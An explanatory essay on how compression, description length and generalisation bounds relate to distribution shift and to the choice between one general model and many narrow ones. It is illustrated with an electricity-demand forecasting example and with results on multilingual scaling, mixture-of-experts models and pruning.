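# Compression, generalisation and robustness when the environment changes

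## What do compression, generalisation and distribution shift mean?

A predictive model is a rule for predicting something unknown about a case from what is already known. A bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income and debts, and a weather service's model estimates tomorrow's chance of rain from today's air pressure. People build such rules from past cases and apply them to new ones. Three ideas from statistics and information theory describe how well this can work. Compression means writing data in fewer symbols by exploiting its regularities. Generalisation means predicting well on cases that were not used to build the model. Distribution shift is a change in the process that produces the cases, so that new ones differ systematically from old ones.

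Anyone with many things to forecast can use narrow models or a general one, and the three ideas bear on that choice. A narrow model covers one task, place or situation, while a general model covers many by using what they share. In an invented example, a forecaster must predict every evening how much electricity each of 50 towns will use the next day. The inputs are the next day's expected temperature, the day of the week and whether it is a holiday, and the outcome is that day's demand. Inputs like these helped in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), where a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) forecast better with weather and calendar data than with past demand alone on all three data sets.

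The forecaster can keep 50 separate tables, one per town, each listing the expected demand for every temperature band and type of day. Or she can keep one formula for how demand responds to temperature and the calendar, with a small correction for each town's size and habits. Forecasters call the first approach "local" and the second "global". Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, showed that the two are equally general, and that a global model does not require the series to be similar. The two approaches differ in the resources they need and in how well they forecast from limited data. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) explores a middle course, training global models on groups of similar series.

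### Why predicting well and compressing are the same task

The founding paper of information theory contains a small example of the link. Shannon (1948), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, considered a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each independently of the last. Shannon wrote A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split an unbroken string of digits in only one way. A long message then takes on average

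1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75

binary digits, or bits, per letter. Two digits for every letter would take 2.

An outcome with probability p gets a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. The codewords can't all be short, because shorter ones use up more of the possible strings. Once A takes the codeword 0, no other codeword may begin with 0, so half of all possible strings are gone. A codeword of length L uses up a share 1/2ᴸ of the strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 either, so every set of probabilities corresponds to a code with these lengths (give or take rounding), and every such code corresponds to a set of probabilities. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald calls this correspondence the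 most important observation of the tutorial.

Now let A to D stand for four levels of demand in one town, with probabilities taken from the forecaster's statement each evening. She wants to store a year of actual demand levels in the smallest possible file. If she gives probability 1/2 each evening to the level that then occurs, the year takes 365 bits. If she gives it only 1/8, the year takes 1,095 bits. Someone with no forecast, who uses two bits for each day, needs 730. A better forecast therefore makes the file shorter, while a forecast that is confident about the wrong levels makes it longer than having no forecast.

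An outcome with probability 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but a codeword can't be shorter than one bit. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole sequence at once. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the forecast probabilities, keeps the piece for that day's outcome, and divides that piece again for the next day. The width of the final piece is the product of the probabilities forecast for the outcomes that happened. Any number inside it identifies the entire sequence, and a wide piece contains a number with few digits. The total length is within about two bits of the ideal, however long the sequence is.

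Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the log-loss, which developers minimise when they train a language model, is exactly this file length. They also went from compression to prediction by turning gzip, an ordinary compression program, into a predictor, though not a good one. They appended each possible next symbol to a file, measured how much the compressed file grew, and gave the highest probability to the symbol that added least.

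### Description length and the two-part code

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a code fixed in advance. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who has seen a data set can invent a code that gives it the codeword 1, and such a code reveals nothing about the data. Grünwald calculates that for any code chosen before a fair coin is tossed, the chance of shortening the record of the tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

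Regular data, by contrast, can be compressed. Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 from beginning to end, and a one-line computer program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and no method is likely to shorten it noticeably. The third has about four 0s for every 1 but no other pattern, and by the rule above it shrinks to roughly 7,200 bits. Most real data, including electricity demand, resemble the third string in being part pattern and part noise, and a good description has to deal with both.

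A two-part code does so by splitting the description. The first part states a model, H. The second states the data, D, with the model's help, which means stating only what the model fails to predict. The total is

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L stands for length in bits. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message from Alice to Bob. Bob already has the inputs, say the weather records and the calendar for one town. Alice wants to send him the demand figures. She first sends the settings of a model, then the figures in the code that the model's probabilities define, and she picks the settings that make the whole message shortest.

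Suppose her model is a single number, the town's average demand. That takes few bits, but the second part then has to encode the effect of every cold snap and holiday. She could instead send a "model" that lists the demand for every date, which leaves nothing for the second part but makes the first as long as the raw data. The shortest message uses a model between these extremes, in which each detail saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

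Whether a model makes data smaller can depend on whether its own size is counted. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compressed one gigabyte of image patches to less than half its raw size, not counting the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it makes the compressed file about 140 times the size of the original. Sending a model that large is worthwhile only with a vast amount of data, because the space saved can then exceed the size of the model.

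### Training data, new data and the fixed source

Training data are the cases from which someone builds or chooses a model. A low error on them is weak evidence that the model will predict new cases well. If we have 30 days of temperature and demand data, and no two days have the same temperature, a polynomial of degree at most 29 passes through every point. Grünwald writes that such a curve usually follows the random fluctuations as well as the general pattern, and does very badly on a second batch of data from the same source. Statisticians call this overfitting. Alice's list of dates is the extreme case, because it reproduces the past without error but can't forecast tomorrow.

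The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on the data used to choose it and its error on new data from the same source. If the forecaster's formula is off by 3% on average over the three years she used to choose it, and would be off by 5% on average over new days of the same kind, the gap is 2 percentage points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains that so much theory concerns the gap because, once optimisation has made the error on the training data small, the gap is all that is left to worry about. The forecaster cannot observe the gap directly, because she never sees all possible new days, but she can estimate it by setting some days aside and testing the formula on them.

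Most of the theory makes the phrase "from the same source" in this definition precise by assuming that the cases are independent draws from one fixed source. An example is drawing numbered balls from an urn, where someone notes each ball's number, puts it back and shakes the urn before drawing again. The draws are independent because no draw affects the next, and they have the same distribution because nobody changes the contents of the urn. Statisticians call such draws "independent and identically distributed", or "i.i.d.". The probability of a whole sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its members. Under this assumption, a large sample of past draws resembles future draws, and the error rate measured on the sample is a fair estimate of the error rate on future draws.

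Daily demand is neither independent nor identically distributed. Hot days come in runs, so one day's figure helps predict the next, and demand changes over the years as towns gain houses and lose factories. The dependence is easier to handle than the change, because much of Shannon's theory allows each symbol to depend on earlier ones, provided that the source's statistical structure stays constant and that averages over one long sequence match averages over the source as a whole.

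Compression does not require the assumption that data come from a fixed source. We can measure the length of last year's demand file under a given code whether or not that assumption holds, and Grünwald counts this among the attractions of the approach. But anyone who takes the short file as a reason to trust the model next year is relying on the assumption.

### When the source changes

Here, the environment means the process that produces the cases. A distribution shift is a difference between the environment in which a model was fitted or tested and the one in which it is used. Shifts are usually classified by which of these changes: how often each input occurs, p(x); how often each outcome occurs, p(y); or the chance of each outcome given the input, p(y|x).

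In a covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a summer might bring a run of days at 38 °C to towns where temperatures rarely passed 32 °C in the training years. People respond to heat as before, but the tables have no entries for such days, and the shared formula has to extend its curve beyond the data. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) gives a real example from Texas, with training data from 2018 to 2022 and test data from 2024 and 2025, which include the heat dome of summer 2024. This is not a pure covariate shift, because demand in those records also grew by about 1.7% a year, and a given temperature probably went with somewhat more demand in the test years.

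Label shift is a change in the mix of outcomes, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. It arises most naturally where the outcome causes the input. In demand forecasting the input, weather, causes the outcome, so we use a related task here. Suppose the forecaster infers from a town's early-morning meter reading whether its large factory is running that day. The factory has always run five days in seven, so when a reading fits both states equally well, "running" is the better guess and is right five times in seven. Then the factory cuts back to two days a week. Its working days still produce the same readings, but guessing "running" from an ambiguous reading is now right only two times in seven.

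Heat pumps cause the remaining kind, concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes. While a town heats with gas, a cold day adds little to its electricity demand. *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (2025) models a heat pump's average consumption as proportional to the gap between the outdoor temperature and 22 °C, up to a ceiling at a gap of 25 degrees. By that formula, a pump draws 40% of its peak at 12 °C, 80% at 2 °C and all of it at −3 °C. Once enough households have switched, the old entry for a 2 °C weekday is wrong, even though the weather is the same. *Forecasting Residential Heating and Electricity Demand with Scalable, High-Resolution, Open-Source Models* (2025) cites an estimate by Waite and Modi that fully electric heating with current high-efficiency pumps could raise the national peak load in the United States by 70%, and peak demand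 in some colder regions more than fourfold.

Concept shift is the hardest of these to detect because the inputs may look the same. Dive into Deep Learning's textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme example of every "cat" becoming a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so that inspecting them could not reveal the change. According to the chapter, learning a robust model is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new environments relate. The forecaster, however, can see her errors a day later, when the true demand figures arrive. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* describes using such figures to train new models every month so that they can adapt to newly installed appliances and changed habits.

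Whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on what the forecaster records. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the relation between input and outcome are common in tabular data because variables are missing from the tables. For example, if the forecaster had a column for the number of heat pumps in each town, the relation of demand to temperature and pump numbers might well stay stable, and the spread of pumps would become a change in the inputs. Real changes can also involve more than one kind of shift at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes a tunnel because its usual bridge has closed, a change of context that may alter the inputs, their meaning or both.

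In compression, a shift means that a code built for one source has to encode another. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of an MP3 of a dog whistle. The format saves space by discarding frequencies humans can't hear, so it would probably discard the only information in the signal. Delétang and colleagues measured the effect for lossless compression, which discards nothing. A small Transformer of 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, compressed a larger sample of Wikipedia to 17% of its raw size, but it expanded images to 216% of their raw size and speech to 228%. A shift does not harm every model equally. Chinchilla was also trained mainly on text, but it compressed images well, which Delétang and colleagues attribute to its ability to learn the statistics of new material from the stretch it has just processed.

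People make two claims about choices like the forecaster's. The first is that fewer, more general models are better because they need less storage and computation and also predict new cases better. The second is that a model with a long record of good predictions will probably keep predicting well, so a formula that has forecast well for ten years will probably forecast well in the eleventh.

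## Why does one general model cost less than many narrow ones?

The claim that general models need less storage comes down to arithmetic once the forecaster's models have sizes. Suppose each of her 50 tables has 20 entries, ten temperature bands for working days and ten for days off. She writes every entry in ten bits, enough to tell 1,024 levels of demand apart. The tables then take

50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 bits.

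Suppose the shared formula contains 30 numbers of ten bits each, and every town has one ten-bit correction. Formula and corrections together take

30 × 10 + 50 × 10 = 800 bits,

which is 9,200 fewer.

That is only the first part of the two-part code. The second part encodes whatever the model fails to predict, and a formula that serves 50 towns will usually fit each of them less closely than a table made for that town alone. The formula still gives the shorter total description if its errors take fewer than 9,200 extra bits to encode across all the towns, an average of 184 bits per town. With daily forecasts, that is about 0.5 bits a day over one year, or 0.05 over ten.

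If the formula uses an extra half bit a day, then on a typical day it assigns the actual demand level a probability about 30% lower than the tables do. With an extra 0.05 bits, the probability is about 3% lower. So with one year of data the formula can forecast noticeably worse than the tables and still be the better choice by this measure, but with ten years it has to be nearly as good. This is because the forecaster writes down the model only once, while its errors add up every day. With enough data, a narrow model that fits better gives the shorter total.

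Ten bits per number is a simplification, because more data justifies greater precision. By the usual approximation, ten times the data justifies about 1.7 more bits per number. This adds more bits to the tables than to the formula, but it raises the formula's ten-year allowance only to about 0.06 bits a day.

The formula saves bits only when there is more than one town. For one town, the formula and its correction take 310 bits and the table takes 200. For two towns the totals are 320 and 400, and each further town adds 10 bits to the formula's total and 200 to the table's. Likewise, in Montero-Manso and Hyndman's theory of forecasting, the complexity of local methods grows with the number of series, while that of a global method stays constant. On benchmark data, their global linear models could be more accurate than local methods with about a thousandth of the parameters. *Ensembles of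 Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* reports that global models had won the M5 competition and all the then recent forecasting contests on the platform Kaggle.

The forecaster can also make exceptions. Suppose one of the towns is a ski resort whose demand peaks on winter weekends. A table for the resort takes 190 bits more than a correction, and she needs another 50 bits, one per town, to mark which towns have tables. The exception is worthwhile if it removes more than 240 bits of error, or about 0.66 bits a day over one year. A second exception would have to remove only more than 190 bits, because the 50 bits that mark the towns are already included.

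### What the tasks have to share

A formula of 30 numbers can replace 1,000 table entries only because the towns respond to weather and the calendar in similar ways. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay published on a discussion forum, compares a single compact method that works across many domains with an ensemble of narrow methods. It suggests that the more exploitable structure the world has, the better the compact method will do. A commenter objected by imagining a nearly flat plain with a hundred tall, sharp spikes. The plain has plenty of structure to exploit, but a method would have to find each spike separately. The objection is a good one, because if every town followed a strict pattern of its own, unrelated to the others, all 50 tables would forecast well but no short formula could replace them.

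Where tasks do share structure, a general model saves data as well as memory. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, considered a learner that faces n related tasks and uses one representation for all of them, meaning a common way of turning raw inputs into useful features. Baxter proved that the number of examples per task sufficient for good generalisation is of the order of

a + b/n,

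where a depends on how hard a task is for someone who already has the right representation, and b on how hard the representation is to find. A learner that takes each task alone needs of the order of a + b. The forecaster's storage follows the same formula. Her general model takes 10 + 300/n bits per town, which is 310 for one town and 16 for 50. Baxter argued that b is much larger than a in speech and character recognition, so the saving there could be drastic.

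The full theory followed in Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000). An inductive bias is whatever restricts a learner to some candidate rules before it sees the data, and Baxter showed how a learner can acquire a good one from experience with many tasks. If a neural network computes k features with W adjustable weights and learns n tasks together, each task needs on the order of k + W/n examples. A new task of the same kind then needs only on the order of k examples, because the network has already learned the features. Likewise, a 51st town needs only enough data to estimate one correction, whereas a new table would need enough to estimate 20 entries.

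The theory requires about W tasks before the features are reliable for new ones, but in practice far fewer may be enough. Baxter describes an experiment in which features learnt from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, even though the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

In this theory, the upper bound on the examples needed per task never rises as the learner takes on more tasks. Sharing can still do harm, because the bound concerns only the generalisation gap. If no set of features suits all the tasks, the shared model fits even its training data badly, so a small gap doesn't help.

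### When sharing does harm

In machine learning, negative transfer occurs when training on one task makes a model worse at another. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists several causes. Tasks may need conflicting representations, so the shared parameters end up as a poor compromise. A task with far more data may dominate training. Parameter updates that improve performance on one task may also harm performance on another.

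*HUMAID-NER* (2026) reports a possible case of negative transfer in a single model trained to pick out names in tweets about disasters and to classify the events. The model's classification score peaked at 0.748 after three passes through the data and fell to 0.734 by the fifteenth, while its score on names showed no such decline. The paper attributes the fall to conflict between the two tasks, but ordinary overfitting on the classification task could produce a similar curve, and the paper leaves direct measurements of the conflict to future work.

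Joint training can also improve one task with little effect on the others. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) trained a model on three tasks about networks of linked items and compared it with single-task versions that received the same number of updates on their own task. For predicting missing links in one type of network, joint training raised the share of true links found in the top 20 suggestions from 40.4% to 43.4%, while the scores on the other two tasks barely changed.

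The largest body of measurements comes from training models on multiple languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. It scores how much training on one language helps with another, with zero meaning neither help nor harm. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that don't averaged −0.39. On average, then, languages interfered with each other, but less when they had letters and word fragments in common. Some related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped one another. In some other pairs, only one language benefited.

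Longpre and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss, or prediction error, on each language when a model with N parameters learns K languages from D tokens of text each. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The formula is

L = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^−0.04/D^β,

where L∞ is the error that no model can remove and the other letters are fitted constants. The positive exponent 0.11 means that languages compete for space in the model, so that adding languages raises the error unless the model grows. The negative exponent −0.04 means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the others help. Both effects are mild. To go from K languages to 4K without losing quality in any of them, the model has to be 1.4 times as large and read 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language.

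Some of the competition for space may be avoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and finds that measured losses depend on data, computation and evaluation method. But the proof covers only how a model arranges its representations, and a model also has to store each language's vocabulary.

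These experiments also show a break-even point between general and narrow models. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model for one language from scratch with taking a multilingual model and training it further on that language. For models of 2 billion parameters, the multilingual starting point was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't explain why this number differs between languages. The overall pattern is what we would expect from the forecaster's arithmetic, since shared structure helps most when data on the task itself are scarce.

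### Facts that no rule can shorten

Suppose each town holds an annual fair that raises demand, on a date its council chose for its own reasons. Specifying one of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits, so the dates for 50 towns take about 426 bits, which is more than the whole formula takes. If most fairs fell on summer Saturdays, a rule could shorten the list of dates, but the forecaster would still have to record which Saturday each town chose.

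A code is unlikely to shorten a list of arbitrary facts, just as it is unlikely to shorten a record of coin tosses, because there are far too few short codewords to cover all the possibilities. A general model therefore has to store such facts just as narrow models do, and even language models have a limited capacity for them, which researchers have measured in bits per parameter. Generality saves space only on the rest of what a model has to store.

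### Computation in training and in use

Having fewer models directly saves some computation. With one formula, the forecaster refits it when new data arrive, tests it before use, and compares it with its rivals. With 50 tables, she does each of these jobs 50 times.

For large neural networks, using one general model can save much less training computation than memory. The figures from Longpre and colleagues give a rough comparison between four models that each cover K languages and one model that covers 4K. Together, the four narrow models would store four times the parameters of one, read four times the text and take four times the computation to train. The general model stores 1.4 times the parameters of one narrow model and reads 2.74 times the text. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by text, so it rises 3.84 times. Compared with the four narrow models,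 the general model thus saves 65% of the memory and about a third of the text, but only 4% of the training computation. It also takes more computation to use, because each query runs through a model 40% larger than the narrow one that could have answered it.

Broad training can nevertheless be a more efficient way to learn even one narrow skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark demonstrated this with an artificial task in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). The network received a string of binary digits and had to determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple tasks each used a different set of four positions, and a composite task used all 16. The composite task is hard to learn directly because changing any one of the 16 digits changes the answer, so a network that has found 15 of the positions still does no better than chance.

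Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 learnt the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of those within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learnt it within 2 billion. The likely explanation is that the network's first layer (a layer is one stage of its computation) learns the four simple answers and the next layer combines them, so the network never has to solve the 16-digit problem in one step. Shallower networks did worse, which fits this explanation. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 succeeded, and widening that layer to match the larger network's parameter count did not help.

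A narrow skill can require broad training when it builds on simpler skills that the narrow data do not teach separately. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how common such cases are. They point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Once a model is in use, a short description can be a disadvantage because it can require more computation. A short program can print the first million digits of π, but finding the millionth that way takes a long calculation, while a stored list gives it in one step. The forecaster's formula also takes more steps than a table. The difference is too small to notice for 50 forecasts an evening, but it matters for a language model that processes billions of tokens.

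Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that today's language models waste computation because a Transformer has no built-in way to look something up. It uses several early layers to recognise a familiar sequence of tokens as, say, a person's name. Their remedy, Engram, is a large table inside the network. A fixed calculation turns the last few tokens into positions in the table, the model reads the numbers stored there, and a gate reduces their effect when they don't suit the context. Lookup time does not grow with the size of the table.

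Cheng and colleagues then varied how much of a model was table, and found that a mixture of rule and table worked best for language. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the parameters that are idle for any given token from the network into the table. In models of about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109 with about a fifth of the idle parameters in it, but larger shares eventually made it worse. A model of 27 billion parameters with such a table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, than one of equal size and computation without it. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory, outside the specialised processors, reduced speed by less than 3%.

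### Mixture of experts: using part of a large model

The idle parameters in these experiments come from a design called mixture of experts, which most of the largest language models now use. An ordinary, or "dense", Transformer sends every token through all its parameters, whether the question is easy or hard. In a mixture of experts, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains, each layer's main processing block gives way to several parallel blocks, the experts, and a router. The router scores the experts for each token and selects the k with the highest scores. For a token that the model represents as h, the output is

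y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h),

summed over the selected experts, where Eᵢ(h) is the result from expert i and gᵢ(h) is its weight. An expert is a part of one layer that learns together with the rest, so it could not work alone as a town's table can.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives figures for one such system. It has 23 expert layers, each with 128 experts of about 10 million parameters and one shared expert of about 20 million. In each layer, every token passes through the shared expert and six of the 128. Together, the experts hold 29.8 billion parameters, of which a token uses 1.8 billion. The whole model stores 31.75 billion parameters and uses 3.31 billion per token, about a tenth.

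The share of parameters used per token varies from system to system. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion of its one trillion parameters, about 5%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, also uses 49 billion, but out of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

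The design also saves computation in training. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token and can outperform dense models trained with six to seven times the computation.

Mixture of experts doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be available. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, although each token uses only 49 gigabytes of that. *Tying the Loop* proposes letting several layers share the same experts, which reduces storage without changing the computation per token. Removing experts also reduces storage but not computation per token. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examines a model with a quarter of its experts removed. Each token uses as many expert parameters as before, because the router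 selects the same number of experts and their size is unchanged.

The router also makes memory access irregular, which current processors handle poorly, and operators have to keep popular experts from becoming bottlenecks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* also finds that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data. Besides its parameters, a running model has to store a cache of the text it has already processed. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for an input of a million tokens, the Pro model's cache is 10% the size of that of its predecessor, V3.2, and its computation per token is 27% of V3.2's. Those savings come from a different way of handling earlier text, not from the experts.

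### Distillation and pruning: making a small model from a large one

Someone who needs only one skill can try to extract it from a general model. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to each possible answer. In pruning, an engineer removes parts of the large network and usually trains the remainder a little longer to recover lost accuracy. Either way, the resulting model needs less memory and computation per query. Distillation can also combine narrow models into a general one. According to the model index labindex, DeepSeek first trained specialists for separate domains and then distilled them into V4.

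Michaud and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and training from scratch on two narrow tasks. One was to recognise the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of test images correctly, and the small networks had to reach 97%. Pruning needed fewer examples for a given network size than the other two methods. It could also produce smaller networks, since neither distillation nor training from scratch reached 97% consistently with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

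The other task was to predict the next token in Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, and trained what was left on Python files. They compared it with new networks trained from scratch and with students, which were trained to imitate a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned networks predicted much better. But they started with what the general model had learnt, while the students started with random parameters. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the general model, so the result is useful to someone who already has one. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each size of network.

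Removing parts of the network at random worked about as well as choosing them by their estimated importance for Python. When half the neurons and a fifth of the internal channels were removed based on those estimates, further training returned the network to its original loss of about 1.3. When the same proportions were removed at random, the loss after further training was 1.301. The network evidently has no separate set of "Python neurons" that this method of estimating importance can find.

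In the artificial task, pruning did not always make a network strictly narrow. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated composite skills and pruned them to keep only one. In many of the networks, a little more training brought back part of the other skill. Adding a penalty that pushes whole groups of parameters towards zero, and training on the wanted skill before pruning, removed the other skill for good. They did not test whether the pruned digit and Python models had lost their other abilities. A good average score also does not show that a pruned model still handles the rare cases within its task.

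Whether a small specialist can be extracted from a general model without losing performance depends on how the general model works. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. The model may have many separate mechanisms, each for its own task. An engineer should then in principle be able to copy out the relevant ones and get a small specialist that performs just as well. Alternatively, the model may apply a single method to everything, in which case a specialist of equal strength may need most of the original.

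## Why should a shorter model predict new cases better?

A model can fit past data well because it has captured a real pattern or because it happens to match the noise. The more models someone tries, the more likely one of them is to fit by chance. There are far fewer short models than long ones, so a short model that fits well is less likely to do so by chance. A few lines of algebra turn this argument into a numerical guarantee.

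### From one model to many

Suppose the forecaster gives a forecast a loss of 1, called a miss, if it is off by more than 5%, and a loss of 0 otherwise. A model's observed miss rate is its share of misses on past data, and its true miss rate is the share it would have over unlimited new days from the same source. One year in 50 towns gives n = 18,250 town-days, which we treat for now as independent draws.

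Take a single formula that she wrote down before looking at any of these days. Its observed miss rate will be close to its true one, for the same reason that a long run of fair coin tosses comes out close to half heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, puts a number on this. The chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most

2e^(−2nε²).

With 18,250 town-days, the chance of a difference above 0.01 is at most about 5%, and the chance of one above 0.02 is below one in a million.

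But the forecaster chooses her model after looking at the data, so the calculation for a single model no longer applies. One person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly calling ten coin tosses in a row, so we should be surprised if they succeed. If 1,024 people try, though, we should expect about one to succeed, and that person's record is no evidence of skill.

She therefore needs a limit on the chance that any of the candidates misleads her. There are at most 2ᴮ models with descriptions of B bits. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any B-bit model has a gap above ε is at most

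2ᴮ × 2e^(−2nε²).

Let d be the risk of being misled that she is willing to accept. Setting the expression equal to d and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = B ln 2 + ln(2/d), and therefore

ε = √((B ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − d, every B-bit model has a gap no larger than this, including the one she chooses, however she searched for it.

For d = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.12 for the 800-bit formula and at most 0.44 for the 10,000-bit tables. If each missed on 10% of past days, she could be 95% confident that the formula's true miss rate is below 23%, but only that the tables' rate is below 54%. The gap depends mainly on the number of bits per case, which is 0.044 for the formula and 0.55 for the tables. Ten years of data would reduce the gaps to 0.04 and 0.14.

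The tables can still have the better guarantee if they fit the past much more closely. With one year of data, their observed miss rate would have to be more than 0.31 below the formula's, and with ten years, about 0.10 below. More data favours the longer model, as it did when she compared total file lengths.

These gaps are upper limits, and real gaps are usually much smaller. Each table entry uses an average of about 18 days of data, enough to estimate typical demand fairly well, so the tables' error rate is unlikely to be 44 percentage points higher on new days than on old ones. The limit is that high because it has to hold for all 2^10,000 possible sets of tables, including absurd ones. A shorter model that fits equally well therefore has a better guarantee, but it won't always forecast better.

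Treating the days as independent, however, makes both guarantees look stronger than they are, because neighbouring towns have much the same weather on the same day. In the extreme case where all 50 towns together counted as one case per date, n would be 365, and the formula's gap could be as large as 0.87.

The argument also works for models of different lengths. A codeword of length L uses a share 1/2ᴸ, and these shares add up to at most 1. The forecaster can therefore give each model a risk of d/2ᴸ out of the total risk d, and the same formula then holds for every model with its own length L in place of B. The proof in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) divides the risk this way.

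For a model that makes no mistakes on the data, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a tighter limit on the true error, (B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n, without the square root. A model with a true miss rate of ε has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ of making no misses in n cases, which is at most e^(−nε). When ε is small, this is far below Hoeffding's figure. A formula with no misses in the year would have a true miss rate of at most 3%, and tables with no misses would have a rate of at most 38%.

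### Choosing the code

The step from one model to 2ᴮ models is valid only if the list of models existed before anyone saw the data. If the forecaster gave her tables the codeword 1 only after fitting them, it would be invalid to calculate a gap of about 0.01 from B = 1.

She may try several codes if she adds the bits needed to identify the one she used. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of rounding a model's numbers and reported the best result. They added four bits to the description, enough to identify one of ten.

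A further objection is that a model is short only relative to a code. A utility that has used the same tables for years could assign them a one-bit codeword before the new year's data arrive. The gap of 0.01 would then be legitimate, because nobody chose the tables to fit that year. Giving a model a short codeword is a bet, made before seeing the data, that the model will fit them well. If the bet is bad, the guarantee still holds but is useless, because the models with short codewords fit badly.

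General-purpose programming languages make the choice of code somewhat less arbitrary. A program in one language will run in another if a translator is included, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. The translator can still take thousands of bits, which is negligible compared with a large network but longer than the forecaster's whole formula.

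### Why no code suits every world

The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory show that, averaged over all possible worlds, no method predicts unseen cases better than any other. For example, suppose demand each day is either high or low, and every sequence of days is equally likely. Half of the sequences that match the past then continue with "high" and half with "low", so any rule for predicting the next day, simple or complicated, is right half the time.

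The theorems do not contradict the guarantee. There are 2^18,250 possible records of high and low demand for a year of town-days, and formulas of 800 bits can reproduce at most 2^800 of them. For almost all of these records, every short formula has an observed miss rate near one half. The guarantee then correctly puts its true miss rate near one half too, so the formula is useless for prediction. The proof does not assume that the world is simple, but a short model can fit well only if the world has regularities that the chosen code can express briefly, and mathematics can't settle whether it does.

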